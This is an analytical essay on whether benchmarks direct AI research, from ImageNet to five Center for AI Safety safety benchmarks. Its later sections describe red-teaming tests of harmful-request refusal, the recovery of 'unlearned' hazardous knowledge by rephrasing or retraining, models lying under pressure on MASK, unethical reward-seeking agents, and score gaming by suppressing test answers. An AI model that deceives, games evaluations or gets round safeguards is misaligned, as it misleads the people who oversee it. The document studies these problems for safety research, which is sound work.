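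Such a large change within a year of a single contest was probably not a coincidence, but researchers would probably have switched to neural networks without the ImageNet contest, though perhaps a few years later. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a neural network from 1989. AlexNet's builders ran it on graphics cards, which let them go from about 10,000 parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to 60 million. Andrew Ng and his students had already shown that these chips could speed up training enormously. Neural networks were also improving on other image datasets and in language processing.

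ImageNet also gave researchers 1.3 million labelled photographs to train on, far more than academics had ever had, and AlexNet could not have worked without a collection of roughly that size. Some of ImageNet's influence therefore came from its training data. The builder of an exam such as Humanity's Last Exam, which consists only of test questions, can't expect the same influence.

As with the speech contest, the clearest change after ImageNet was in the methods researchers used. The publication estimates count papers by technique, so they can't show whether ImageNet led anyone to work on object recognition instead of something else.

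### How unevenly researchers use benchmarks

The speech contest and ImageNet are famous because they succeeded. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader sample of 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, drawn from Papers With Code, then the largest public catalogue of benchmark results. Only 51% of them had results from three or more points in time.

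The true share of benchmarks that go unused could be higher or lower than this suggests. The count leaves out benchmarks with no reported results, which would raise the share. But Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the catalogue contained only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned were probably used. Even so, Hendrycks seems to be right that a large share of benchmarks fail.

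Among the benchmarks that researchers do use, a minority account for much of the use. Ott and colleagues looked at language datasets with first results in 2018 and found that the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the rest combined. In computer vision the figure was 21%. Across datasets of all ages, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision accounted for as many papers as all the others. Hendrycks's preferential-attachment model predicts this lopsided pattern, but it would also arise if some datasets were much better than others.

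Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, found a similar concentration while building a search engine for datasets. In each of the four fields they studied (language, vision, robotics and general machine learning), more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving on ordinary roads. To identify the datasets, they wrote a program that tagged a paper as using a dataset if the paper cited the dataset's source and named the dataset at least twice in sections about experiments or results. The program tagged 17,495 papers, and 92.5% of the 200 tags they checked by hand were correct.

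The program could recognise only datasets listed on Papers With Code, so papers that relied on obscure data dropped out of the sample. This probably makes dataset use look more concentrated than it is. As with LIBERO, heavy use of KITTI doesn't show that the dataset changed what roboticists worked on.

Bernard Koch had measured concentration in more detail before he wrote the history with Peterson. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, using 26,691 papers from Papers With Code. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets, dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, and the average is $\bar{x}$, the coefficient with a correction for small samples is

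$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, has a coefficient of 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language processing, where the result also depended somewhat on the statistical model.

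They also checked where each task's datasets came from. In the median task, researchers had built 62.5% of the datasets for that task, but 57.8% of the papers used a dataset from another task. Image generation is an extreme case. It became a major research area even though only about 7% of its papers used datasets built for generating images. The rest borrowed datasets from other tasks, mostly in computer vision.

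This is some evidence against the idea that researchers won't work on a problem until it has its own benchmark. Hendrycks could answer that image generation still had usable tests, even if their builders had another purpose. But in that case, people who already wanted to generate images looked for a way to measure their progress, and the tests' builders did not direct them to the problem.

Koch and colleagues found that datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset use they recorded. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. Half of the popular ones had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Chu and colleagues found a similar link for safety benchmarks.

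Seven of the 20 popular datasets came with their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Being part of a competition made no detectable difference. A leaderboard is easy to set up, but this comparison doesn't establish that adding one makes a dataset more popular. Builders who expect many users are probably more likely to make one, and 40 datasets are too few to separate the leaderboard's effect from the builder's ambition or reputation.

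### Why the choice of test favours some methods

Which model ranks first on a benchmark can depend heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Benchmark Lottery* using SuperGLUE, which averages scores over eight language tasks. They recalculated the averages of about 55 models using only some of the tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and the rankings of the top three disagreed in almost 60 of the sets.

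They found even more disagreement between individual tasks in VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks on which they compared 32 models. They measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. A new method might therefore look like a success or a failure depending on which tasks the benchmark's builders chose.

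Dehghani and colleagues think that this affects what researchers build. They found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to language models had used GLUE, the standard benchmark for such models at the time. By their count, seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This suits Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, because they can directly relate the words in one text to those in another. They suggest that researchers might have put more work into alternatives such as convolutional networks if GLUE had used different but equally reasonable tasks.

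The recalculated rankings show that the choice of tasks can change the winner. The suggestion about convolutional networks is more speculative, since nobody knows what researchers would have done with another version of GLUE. Transformers later did very well in image recognition, where GLUE's tasks gave them no advantage, so they probably would have become dominant anyway. A benchmark's bias seems more likely to decide which method wins when the methods are nearly equal.

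Dehghani and colleagues also describe how a test becomes hard to avoid. Reviewers complain that a paper doesn't use some well-known dataset, or that its method falls short of the record on it, and researchers learn to choose the tests that reviewers expect. One example is SNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Researchers found that a model could often get the right answer from just one of the sentences, yet people working on this kind of inference still saw the test as practically compulsory.

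Interviews give some idea of the pressure researchers feel to do well on benchmarks. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, eight of whom worked in research. One of the eight, who led an AI team, said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. This claim is stronger than saying that reviewers reject papers without benchmark results, because a paper can report results that don't beat the previous best.

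Koch and Peterson nearly agree with him. They write that a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences. Taken literally, both claims are too strong, because the conferences also publish theoretical work, and NeurIPS introduced a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. But a student who wants to publish a new method would be unwise to ignore the standard tests, which is the career incentive that Hendrycks and Woodside describe.

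Another of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees, a doctoral student in medical AI, supported Hendrycks's theory more directly by saying that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. This is the only testimony in the study about people moving between problems. However, the student, who was developing benchmarks, was giving a general impression and did not describe how a dataset had changed their own plans.

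The interviewees who worked on products and policy used benchmarks differently. They found benchmarks helpful for comparing two versions of a model, but few would rely on a score to decide whether a model was ready for use. One had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. If that is typical, benchmarks influence academics more than they influence companies' product teams.

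### Three other explanations

Research on a problem may grow after a benchmark appears because the benchmark's builders chose a problem that was already attracting attention. Ott and colleagues noticed that the new language benchmarks of 2020 were mostly about inference and reasoning, probably because models were getting better at them. The builders seem to have followed the field here, so if research on reasoning later grew, that would be poor evidence that their benchmarks caused the growth.

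The speech contest is the best historical counterexample. DARPA announced it when speech recognition was out of favour, so Sears and Wayne can't have been responding to a rush of interest. If researchers then moved into the subject, something about DARPA's programme attracted them, though it may have been the grants rather than the contest.

Researchers may also take up a benchmark only once progress on it has become possible. Ott and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 1,079 curves by shape, each showing the best score on a benchmark over time. In 241 of them, the score stayed nearly flat for a long period and then rose suddenly. For these benchmarks at least, a clear target didn't produce steady progress. Ott and colleagues suggest that some sudden gains came from techniques borrowed from other areas, as when language researchers adopted networks designed for images.

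This explanation also accounts for much of what happened in 1987 and 2012. Hidden Markov models needed faster computers and more digital data than researchers had in the 1960s. Neural networks competed on benchmarks throughout the 1990s and 2000s without taking over the field. Their boom came after AlexNet's builders combined a large dataset with fast chips. ImageNet had been available since 2009, so the benchmark alone can't explain the timing of the boom.

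The benchmark may still have contributed by making the breakthrough obvious. Without a shared test, a research group that announced a much better image classifier in 2012 would have had to persuade sceptics one at a time. AlexNet beat its competitors on the same photographs, so nobody could reasonably argue that its builders had chosen easier ones. Such a clear result could speed up a change by several years without being its underlying cause.

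This would be a mixed result for Hendrycks. It fits his advice to keep ideas in reserve for a technical advance, but a benchmark that works only when progress is about to begin can't do much for the safety problems where researchers are most stuck.

The third possibility is that money and computing power drive both the benchmarks and the research. In speech recognition, DARPA paid for both. In the deep-learning period, large companies had the most data and computers, and they hired many of the leading researchers. Google founded Google Brain in 2011, a year before AlexNet's win, so at least some of the investment came first. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government. Companies and the elite academics connected with them also produced most of the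 benchmarks that other researchers used.

Research may also influence benchmarks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a sociological account of AI research from 1956 to 2021, describes deep learning and benchmarking as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled. Because it was hard to explain how these networks worked, researchers found it harder to judge them in other ways and relied on benchmarks even more. If so, benchmarks and deep learning are closely connected partly because deep learning made benchmarks more important.

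A comparison with similar problems that gained no benchmark would help to separate these explanations. Let $B$ be the number of papers a year on a problem with a new benchmark and $C$ the number on a comparable problem without one. A simple estimate of the benchmark's effect is

$$(B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose research on the first problem, which has a benchmark, grew from 40 papers a year to 120, while research on the second, which doesn't, grew from 40 to 90 in the same period. The estimated effect of the benchmark would be 30 extra papers a year, compared with 80 if the researcher looked only at the first problem. The researcher would need many such pairs, and would have to count papers by subject rather than by whether they cite the benchmark.

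The comparison would still overstate the effect of benchmarks if their builders correctly anticipated where the field was going. Using problems whose planned benchmarks were abandoned for unrelated reasons, such as a lost grant, would reduce this bias. None of the studies by Koch, Ott, Viswanathan, Dehghani and their colleagues makes such a comparison, and neither does Koch and Peterson's history. Koch and colleagues say their study doesn't test whether powerful institutions use benchmarks to shape the research agenda.

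### Progress or narrowing

Hardt, like the critics of benchmarks, assumes that benchmarks direct research, but he defends them on their results. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended keeping a test set locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over small improvements. In theory this should have made the scores meaningless, yet the field advanced quickly, and Hardt regards ImageNet as inseparable from the deep-learning revolution.

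Hardt accepts much of the case against benchmarks. He agrees that they can perpetuate social biases, that building large datasets has exploited poorly paid workers, and that benchmarks give big technology companies an advantage. He thinks the scientific success of benchmarks still needs an explanation.

Koch and Peterson are more worried about what researchers stopped doing. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of examples it had trained on. These graphs gave researchers a reason to invent methods that needed less data, and that reason weakened when tables that reported only accuracy largely replaced them. Koch and Peterson make a similar argument about methods that are easier to explain or need less computing power. If a researcher's career depends on record scores, the safest choice is to make a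 small change to the current best method.

Some researchers in industry described the same caution to Koch and Peterson. A principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computing power the path of least resistance, because it guarantees some improvement, whereas a new idea may produce none. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single very productive crop. But they suggest that the focus on narrow commercial tasks brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI than decades of free exploration had.

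However, benchmarks alone did not produce the monoculture. Between the late 1980s and 2012, researchers competed on benchmarks with decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks, and no approach stayed ahead permanently. Koch and Peterson explain that the methods were about equally accurate with the limited data and computers of the time, and that reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities such as simplicity and efficiency. The field narrowed after neural networks began to improve reliably with size and companies could afford to keep making them bigger.

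Hardt's defence and Koch and Peterson's criticism both rely mainly on changes in the methods researchers used. Researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistics, and later replaced most other techniques with deep learning. Hendrycks wants to change which problems researchers work on, so that someone who would have worked on image recognition works on honesty or power-seeking instead. The speech contest is the closest historical precedent for bringing people to an unpopular problem, but DARPA also paid the winners. The Center for AI Safety can't attach grants on that scale to its benchmarks, so they are a harder test of whether a well-designed benchmark can attract researchers by itself.

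## Which safety benchmarks drew researchers to a new problem, and which did not?

Between 2020 and 2025, Hendrycks and his collaborators released five benchmarks on different safety problems: ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, HarmBench, WMDP and MASK. WMDP, which tests whether researchers can make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seems to have done the most to draw researchers to a neglected problem. HarmBench seems to have more users, but many researchers were already working on its problem before it came out. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, which cover moral behaviour, show fewer signs of outside use, and MASK is too recent to judge.

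### Moral judgement and moral conduct

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test of whether language models can predict moral judgements that most people share. Its more than 130,000 examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuitions. In one example, someone asks for help walking the dog, and the model should accept the excuse that the dog went out half an hour ago but reject the excuse that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The researchers avoided real moral dilemmas and discarded examples on which their paid annotators disagreed.

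The scoring is strict. In the parts on justice and duties, the examples come in small groups, and a model gets credit only if it judges the whole group correctly. With four yes-or-no judgements in a group, a model that guesses succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 6.25\%$$

and a model that gets each judgement right 80% of the time succeeds on only about 41% of groups, if its errors are independent. Across all five parts, guessing earns an average of 24.2%. The best baseline, a language model called ALBERT-xxlarge that the builders trained on ETHICS examples, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test. It averaged 47.9% on a harder version, from which the builders had filtered many questions with superficial clues to the answer. A smaller model, BERT-base, fell from 51.6% to 24.0% on the harder version, which is no better than guessing.

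ETHICS followed most of the design rules that Hendrycks and Woodside later wrote down. It had a known floor, low starting scores, automatic scoring and several baselines. But in their 2022 survey of safety problems, they wrote that only a handful of people were working on moral decision-making. Their definition of the area included building models that understand ethical systems, which is what ETHICS tests. Hendrycks, who helped build the benchmark, would probably have noticed if it had drawn many researchers to the subject in its first two years.

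Some outsiders did use ETHICS. *EALM* (2023) found that the structure of ETHICS was awkward for AI models, so it rebuilt the data as pairs of questions and answers and added a new dataset. The usual way to run ETHICS was to train a model on each part and then test it on that part, which was normal in 2020, but by 2023 most people typed questions into a chatbot instead. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that datasets outlast methods, and the ETHICS examples did remain usable after methods changed, though only after someone had reworked them.

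Much of the other visible follow-up comes from Hendrycks himself. His publications page at FAR.AI, a research organisation, includes a study that uses the well-being part of ETHICS to test whether language models learn a concept of human welfare. The Center for AI Safety labels seven papers on its research list "Machine Ethics", from ETHICS in 2020 to a study of AI well-being in 2026, and Hendrycks co-wrote six of them. The list would naturally favour the Center's own staff, so it can't show that other researchers stayed away. It does show that one determined group can keep a topic going for years, but not that the benchmark attracted researchers from outside that group.

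MACHIAVELLI (2023) shifted the focus from moral judgement to conduct. Alexander Pan, Jun Shern Chan and their colleagues used text adventure games to test how an AI agent behaves when bad behaviour is rewarded. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that Hendrycks co-wrote with Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and others, the agent reads a passage of a story, picks an action from a menu and earns a reward when it reaches one of its goals. Some of the actions are unethical, and the benchmark tracks them.

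The first MACHIAVELLI results compared agents trained only to earn rewards with language models such as GPT-4. The reward-trained agents achieved the most and behaved worst. GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between achievement and good behavior. Each result therefore has at least two parts, how much the agent achieved and how badly it behaved, and a researcher can improve one by worsening the other. This breaks the rule about a single headline number and makes it harder to say which of two agents is better.

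MACHIAVELLI is well known, but *AI Deception* and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) both describe it without running it. The second paper mentions it alongside HarmBench as an attempt to measure values that had been discussed only in theory. These mentions show only that researchers know of the benchmark, and one of the two works shares an author with it. Of the five benchmarks, MACHIAVELLI seems the most likely to be cited more than it is used, though two mentions are little evidence for that.

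This may be because running MACHIAVELLI requires a researcher to guide an agent through long stories in which each choice affects what comes next. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had warned that research on power-seeking might be harder than it looked because it relied on this kind of sequential decision-making, which was less developed than other parts of machine learning. A researcher who wanted to study the ethics of chatbots could find much easier tests.

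### HarmBench and an existing field

HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *HarmBench* that research on this problem lacked a standardised evaluation.

A separate language model, the classifier, labels each response by whether the tested model carried out the request. The score is the share of requests the tested model carried out, so a lower score is better for its developer. The first experiments applied 18 testing methods to 33 models and defences. The builders also released a new way of training models to refuse.

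That large comparison suggests that HarmBench did not draw researchers to a new problem. They must already have been interested in refusals if there were so many methods and defences to compare. The benchmark gave them a common test, which may have helped them make faster progress.

HarmBench has done very well as a common test. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2024 Paper* (2026), in its March edition, ranks it seventh among papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings. But a ranking of influence is weak evidence of how many people ran the test. The number of stars on a benchmark's code is slightly closer to a measure of use, though a star is only a bookmark. SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety* showed 964 stars in late May 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, showed 121 for WMDP, from a count about nine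 months older. The gap is too large for the difference in dates to explain.

Downloads suggest that people run HarmBench. In early June 2026, Hugging Face's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* listed 13,500 beside the main classifier, a figure that on that site normally means downloads in the past month. There are far fewer users than downloads, because one laboratory's automated scripts can download the same file hundreds of times. The figure for the classifier that handles requests with images was only 41. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's advice not to mix images and text without a strong reason, although there may simply have been less demand for testing images.

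Catalogues of papers are much less helpful. In June 2026 the *HarmBench* page on the site Awesome Papers recorded 8,603 downloads of the dataset but listed only seven papers that use it, which is implausibly few for such a prominent benchmark. Judging by their titles, several of them look for weaknesses in models' safeguards. One, *CorrSteer*, presents a general method for steering what a model writes. Finding weaknesses is useful if developers then fix them, but more such papers wouldn't by themselves make any model safer.

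### How WMDP works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They built it because AI companies and governments kept their tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers had no way to measure whether they were reducing such knowledge in models. They thought the lack of a public benchmark was holding back research on removing it. This is Hendrycks's theory applied to a single problem, and he was one of the paper's two senior authors.

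The benchmark consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public test can't contain instructions for building a weapon, so the questions test a proxy, which is knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or needed before using it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts flagged anything they considered sensitive, and two more specialists reviewed the biology and chemistry questions. Lawyers then checked the benchmark against US export rules.

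This work cost more than $200,000, several times the $30,000 that Duan estimated for a typical benchmark. One version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, which comes to about $48 each. The benchmark that researchers now use has 3,668 questions.

WMDP can measure what a model knows, but its main purpose is to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. A successful method lowers the WMDP score towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, without changing the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues check those abilities with MMLU (Hendrycks's general-knowledge exam) and MT-Bench (a test of conversation).

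They also followed the rule about publishing a method that beats a simple baseline. Their method, which they called CUT, adjusts the numbers inside the model that represent a piece of text as the model processes it. First they ask the original model to act as a novice in a hazardous subject, then as an expert, and record the model's internal state $M(\cdot)$ each time. The difference between the two states gives a direction that roughly stands for not knowing the subject:

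$$h = M(\text{novice}) - M(\text{expert})$$

Training then pursues two goals at once. When the updated model $M'$ reads hazardous text $x_f$, its internal state should move in the direction $h$. When it reads ordinary text $x_r$, its state should stay where it was. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\| M'(x_f) - (M(x_f) + c\,h) \|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\| M'(x_r) - M(x_r) \|^2$$

in which $c$ sets how far to push and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to preserving the rest. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia articles. The method changes only three of the model's layers, so it needs less memory than retraining the whole model.

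Li and colleagues compared CUT with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. All figures except those for MT-Bench are percentages.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| After SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| After SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
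| After CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

In biology, the original model scored 40.5 points above guessing. CUT removed 89% of that advantage, while SCRUB, the next best method, removed half. LLMU barely reduced the hazardous knowledge and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. A newcomer could see from these results that progress was possible, and that there was room for more because CUT had also removed much of what the model knew about introductory virology and computer security.

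Li and colleagues tested their result in three other ways. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to pick the right answers from the model's internal state, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack on a larger unlearned model, using just one question from each of the two subjects. The attack still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though it had needed fewer than 50 to get answers from the original model. Finally, they scored the models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The scores were similar to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so WMDP seems to stand in reasonably well for the more dangerous material.

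### Did WMDP redirect unlearning research?

Unlearning was an established subject by 2024. Computer scientists had studied it since at least 2015, and privacy laws that let people demand that their data be deleted had given them a practical reason to do so. Most early methods removed individual records or facts. In 2023, researchers tried to remove broader subjects from language models, including the world of Harry Potter, and Google organised a contest on unlearning. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared five months after WMDP, noted increasing interest in unlearning for language models and cited work from 2022 and 2023 as part of it.

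So WMDP didn't create the field of unlearning, and it probably didn't cause most of the field's growth. Other new benchmarks came out the same year. One tests whether a model can forget 200 well-known people, and another, MUSE, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. If papers on unlearning multiplied after March 2024, each of these benchmarks could have caused some of the increase, and so could the general boom in language models.

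WMDP more plausibly changed what researchers tried to make models forget. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested the removal of particular training examples or artificially chosen facts. Since WMDP came out, researchers have also tested new unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) each evaluate a new method on WMDP and MUSE.

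These researchers used both benchmarks, which suggests they want a method that works on any kind of text. They resemble the researchers who used the Pima diabetes data as a toy problem. They would probably have worked on unlearning even if WMDP had not existed.

But without WMDP, developers of general unlearning methods would have had no easy way to test them on hazardous knowledge. They would have had to find biosecurity experts, write the questions, check them for sensitive material and spend something like $200,000 before starting on the method. Few would have done this. Their use of WMDP is better evidence of redirected effort than the heavy use of LIBERO, because a substitute for WMDP would have been so expensive.

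The shift was therefore real but modest. WMDP led people who already worked on unlearning to add a safety problem to their tests. That is less than Hendrycks hopes for, but it still matters, because researchers will now find out whether techniques developed for privacy or copyright also work on hazardous knowledge.

The later papers also closely follow the choices the benchmark's builders made at the start. Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that removing chemistry knowledge was worth the harm to the model's other abilities. *UnlearningSoup* likewise combines only biology and cybersecurity in its main WMDP score. Both 2026 papers still use Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model that is far weaker than the systems people now worry about. Using the same model keeps new results comparable with old ones, but it also makes a good result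 weak evidence that the method would work on a leading model.

WMDP did break one of the design rules, since it reports separate scores for each subject. *UnlearningSoup* repaired this by combining the two accuracies:

$$\text{Forget Acc} = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{Bio Acc})^2 + (\text{Cyber Acc})^2}{2}}$$

This is about 55% for the original Zephyr-7B and about 27% after CUT. Squaring gives more weight to the subject on which the model is more accurate, so successful unlearning in one subject can't easily offset failure in the other. But the number keeps improving as accuracy drops below 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model that scores far below that may be avoiding answers it recognises, which would not show that it has forgotten them.

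### Has the model really forgotten?

By the end of 2024, critics had found serious problems with the success that WMDP seemed to show. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested the unlearning methods LLMU and RMU on WMDP and on a new biology dataset of their own. Li and colleagues had released RMU with the current version of WMDP. Both methods damaged the models' general abilities, LLMU usually more than RMU.

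The larger problem was that the knowledge came back. Doshi and Stickland found that simple changes to how they asked the questions could raise accuracy more than tenfold. In those cases accuracy must have started below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The unlearned model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge. Further training on unrelated material also restored nearly all of the original performance. They concluded that neither method truly unlearns.

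This undermines an assumption behind the benchmark. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to use the knowledge. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but much weaker for one trained to score low, because that model may still have the knowledge.

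The probe and the automated attack were meant to detect hidden knowledge. They found none, and Li and colleagues took that as evidence that the knowledge had really been removed. But a failed attempt to recover knowledge rules out only that way of recovering it. Their attack covered two questions and targeted CUT, not RMU, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone deciding whether a model is safe should give more weight to the attempts that succeeded.

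*Position* (2024) criticizes unlearning benchmarks more broadly. It reports the results of making small, harmless changes to several popular tests. In some cases, the changed tests showed that a model could still access information it had supposedly lost. In others, they showed that the model had lost far more useful knowledge than the original benchmark indicated. The tests were especially weak when a question linked, even loosely, something the model should forget to something it should keep. Standard tests ask about the two separately, but people rarely talk to a chatbot that way.

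*Position* also blames vague goals. If a benchmark doesn't define exactly what the model should forget, the surest way to score well is to suppress answers to the test questions themselves. Researchers then raise their scores but learn little about unlearning.

More evidence has since appeared that unlearning is hard to achieve. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) reviews several studies that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge, some by questioning the model and some by altering it. One study compared eight ways of evaluating unlearning and found that models still resembled their original versions internally. The review describes methods for checking unlearning as understudied compared with methods for doing it.

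We would expect that imbalance if researchers follow the benchmark. A new method can earn a visible score on WMDP, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the knowledge stays removed. *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* still use accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, combined with accuracy on MMLU, a year and a half or more after Doshi and Stickland showed how misleading that measure could be. Researchers need it to compare their results with earlier ones, so they don't abandon it just because it has a known flaw. The flawed language test SNLI stayed in use in much the same way.

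But the benchmark made this criticism possible, because Li and colleagues had published the questions and code that Doshi and Stickland needed to test a claim about hazardous knowledge. Under the earlier private testing, a company could have announced that it had removed knowledge from its model, and no outsider could have checked. The Center for AI Safety also worked on the weakness. In August 2024 it published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, on protections meant to survive later changes to a model, written by a group that included several people who had worked on WMDP.

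### MASK and the honesty researchers Hendrycks expected

MASK measures honesty, as distinct from accuracy. According to the Center for AI Safety, many earlier tests of honesty had measured whether a model's beliefs were correct. MASK first asks a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model lies if it correctly reports that a company recalled a product, but denies the recall when told to act as the company's spokesman. A model that had never heard of the recall would be wrong in both cases, but not dishonest.

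The honesty score depends on how often the model avoids such lies. When the Center released MASK in March 2025, most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but lied readily under pressure on MASK. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The builders also showed that simple methods could raise the score, including one that adjusts the model's internal state somewhat as CUT does. MASK therefore satisfies many of the design rules, including low starting scores and a published method that improves on them.

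Researchers have had only a year and a half to build on MASK, and new work on honesty would be hard to credit to it. In 2022, nearly three years before the benchmark existed, Hendrycks and Woodside called honest AI a new area but predicted that it would probably become less neglected soon. If honesty research has grown since 2025, it might have done so without MASK.

They also recorded the criticism that early honesty research used contrived situations and goaded models into lying. MASK deliberately puts pressure on models, so the criticism may apply to it too. The defence is that researchers would learn very little from a test in which models have no reason to lie.

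### Ease of use or importance?

The five benchmarks differ in how much work they require and in how many people were studying the problem beforehand.

| Benchmark | Earlier interest in the problem | What a researcher has to do | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Very little, even two years after release | Originally, train a model on each part | Some, partly in a rebuilt format |
| MACHIAVELLI | A handful of people on power-seeking | Run an agent through long text games | Few clear signs |
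| HarmBench | Many existing methods and defences | Collect responses and run a classifier | Heavy |
| WMDP | An active field with other goals | Ask multiple-choice questions before and after unlearning | Regular, in papers on unlearning |
| MASK | New in 2022, but likely to grow | Compare neutral answers with answers under pressure | Too early to say |

Importance, as Hendrycks and Woodside rated it, doesn't explain the differences. They gave honesty, moral decision-making and power-seeking the same top rating, but the benchmarks on the last two got less outside use than HarmBench and WMDP. Other researchers may disagree with those ratings. Companies that sell chatbots also have much more reason to care whether their products refuse harmful requests than how a model behaves in a text adventure.

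Ease of use better explains which benchmarks drew researchers. HarmBench and WMDP need little more than a script and a model, while MACHIAVELLI needs much more. But ease of use doesn't seem to be enough. ETHICS was easy to run by the standards of 2020, when researchers routinely trained a language model on a dataset before testing it, yet only a handful of researchers worked on machine ethics after its release.

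Earlier interest in the problem is the explanation that best fits the four older benchmarks. Researchers who used HarmBench and WMDP were already developing methods and needed somewhere to test them, while ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI depended on researchers starting to develop methods for a problem they hadn't worked on. This is close to what Duan expected. Four cases can't settle the matter, particularly as the two benchmarks with the most earlier interest were also easy to run.

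If this explanation is right, a benchmark builder who wants to draw researchers to a neglected problem should look for an active group working on a related one. WMDP did this with unlearning. Someone who wanted more research on power-seeking might do better to add a measure of it to a test that developers of AI agents already run than to release a separate benchmark.

In general, builders of safety benchmarks also seem to favour familiar problems. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they examine. They found that 170 test for known dangers with predetermined prompts, and only two could reveal dangers nobody had foreseen. So even if researchers follow benchmarks, most of the available ones will lead them to known risks.

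### What else the Center supplied

Besides publishing benchmarks, the Center for AI Safety gave safety researchers free access to powerful computers, taught courses on machine-learning safety and supported workshops. Any of these could bring someone to a safety problem. A researcher who took a course and then ran the WMDP benchmark, for example, might have become interested in the problem because of the course.

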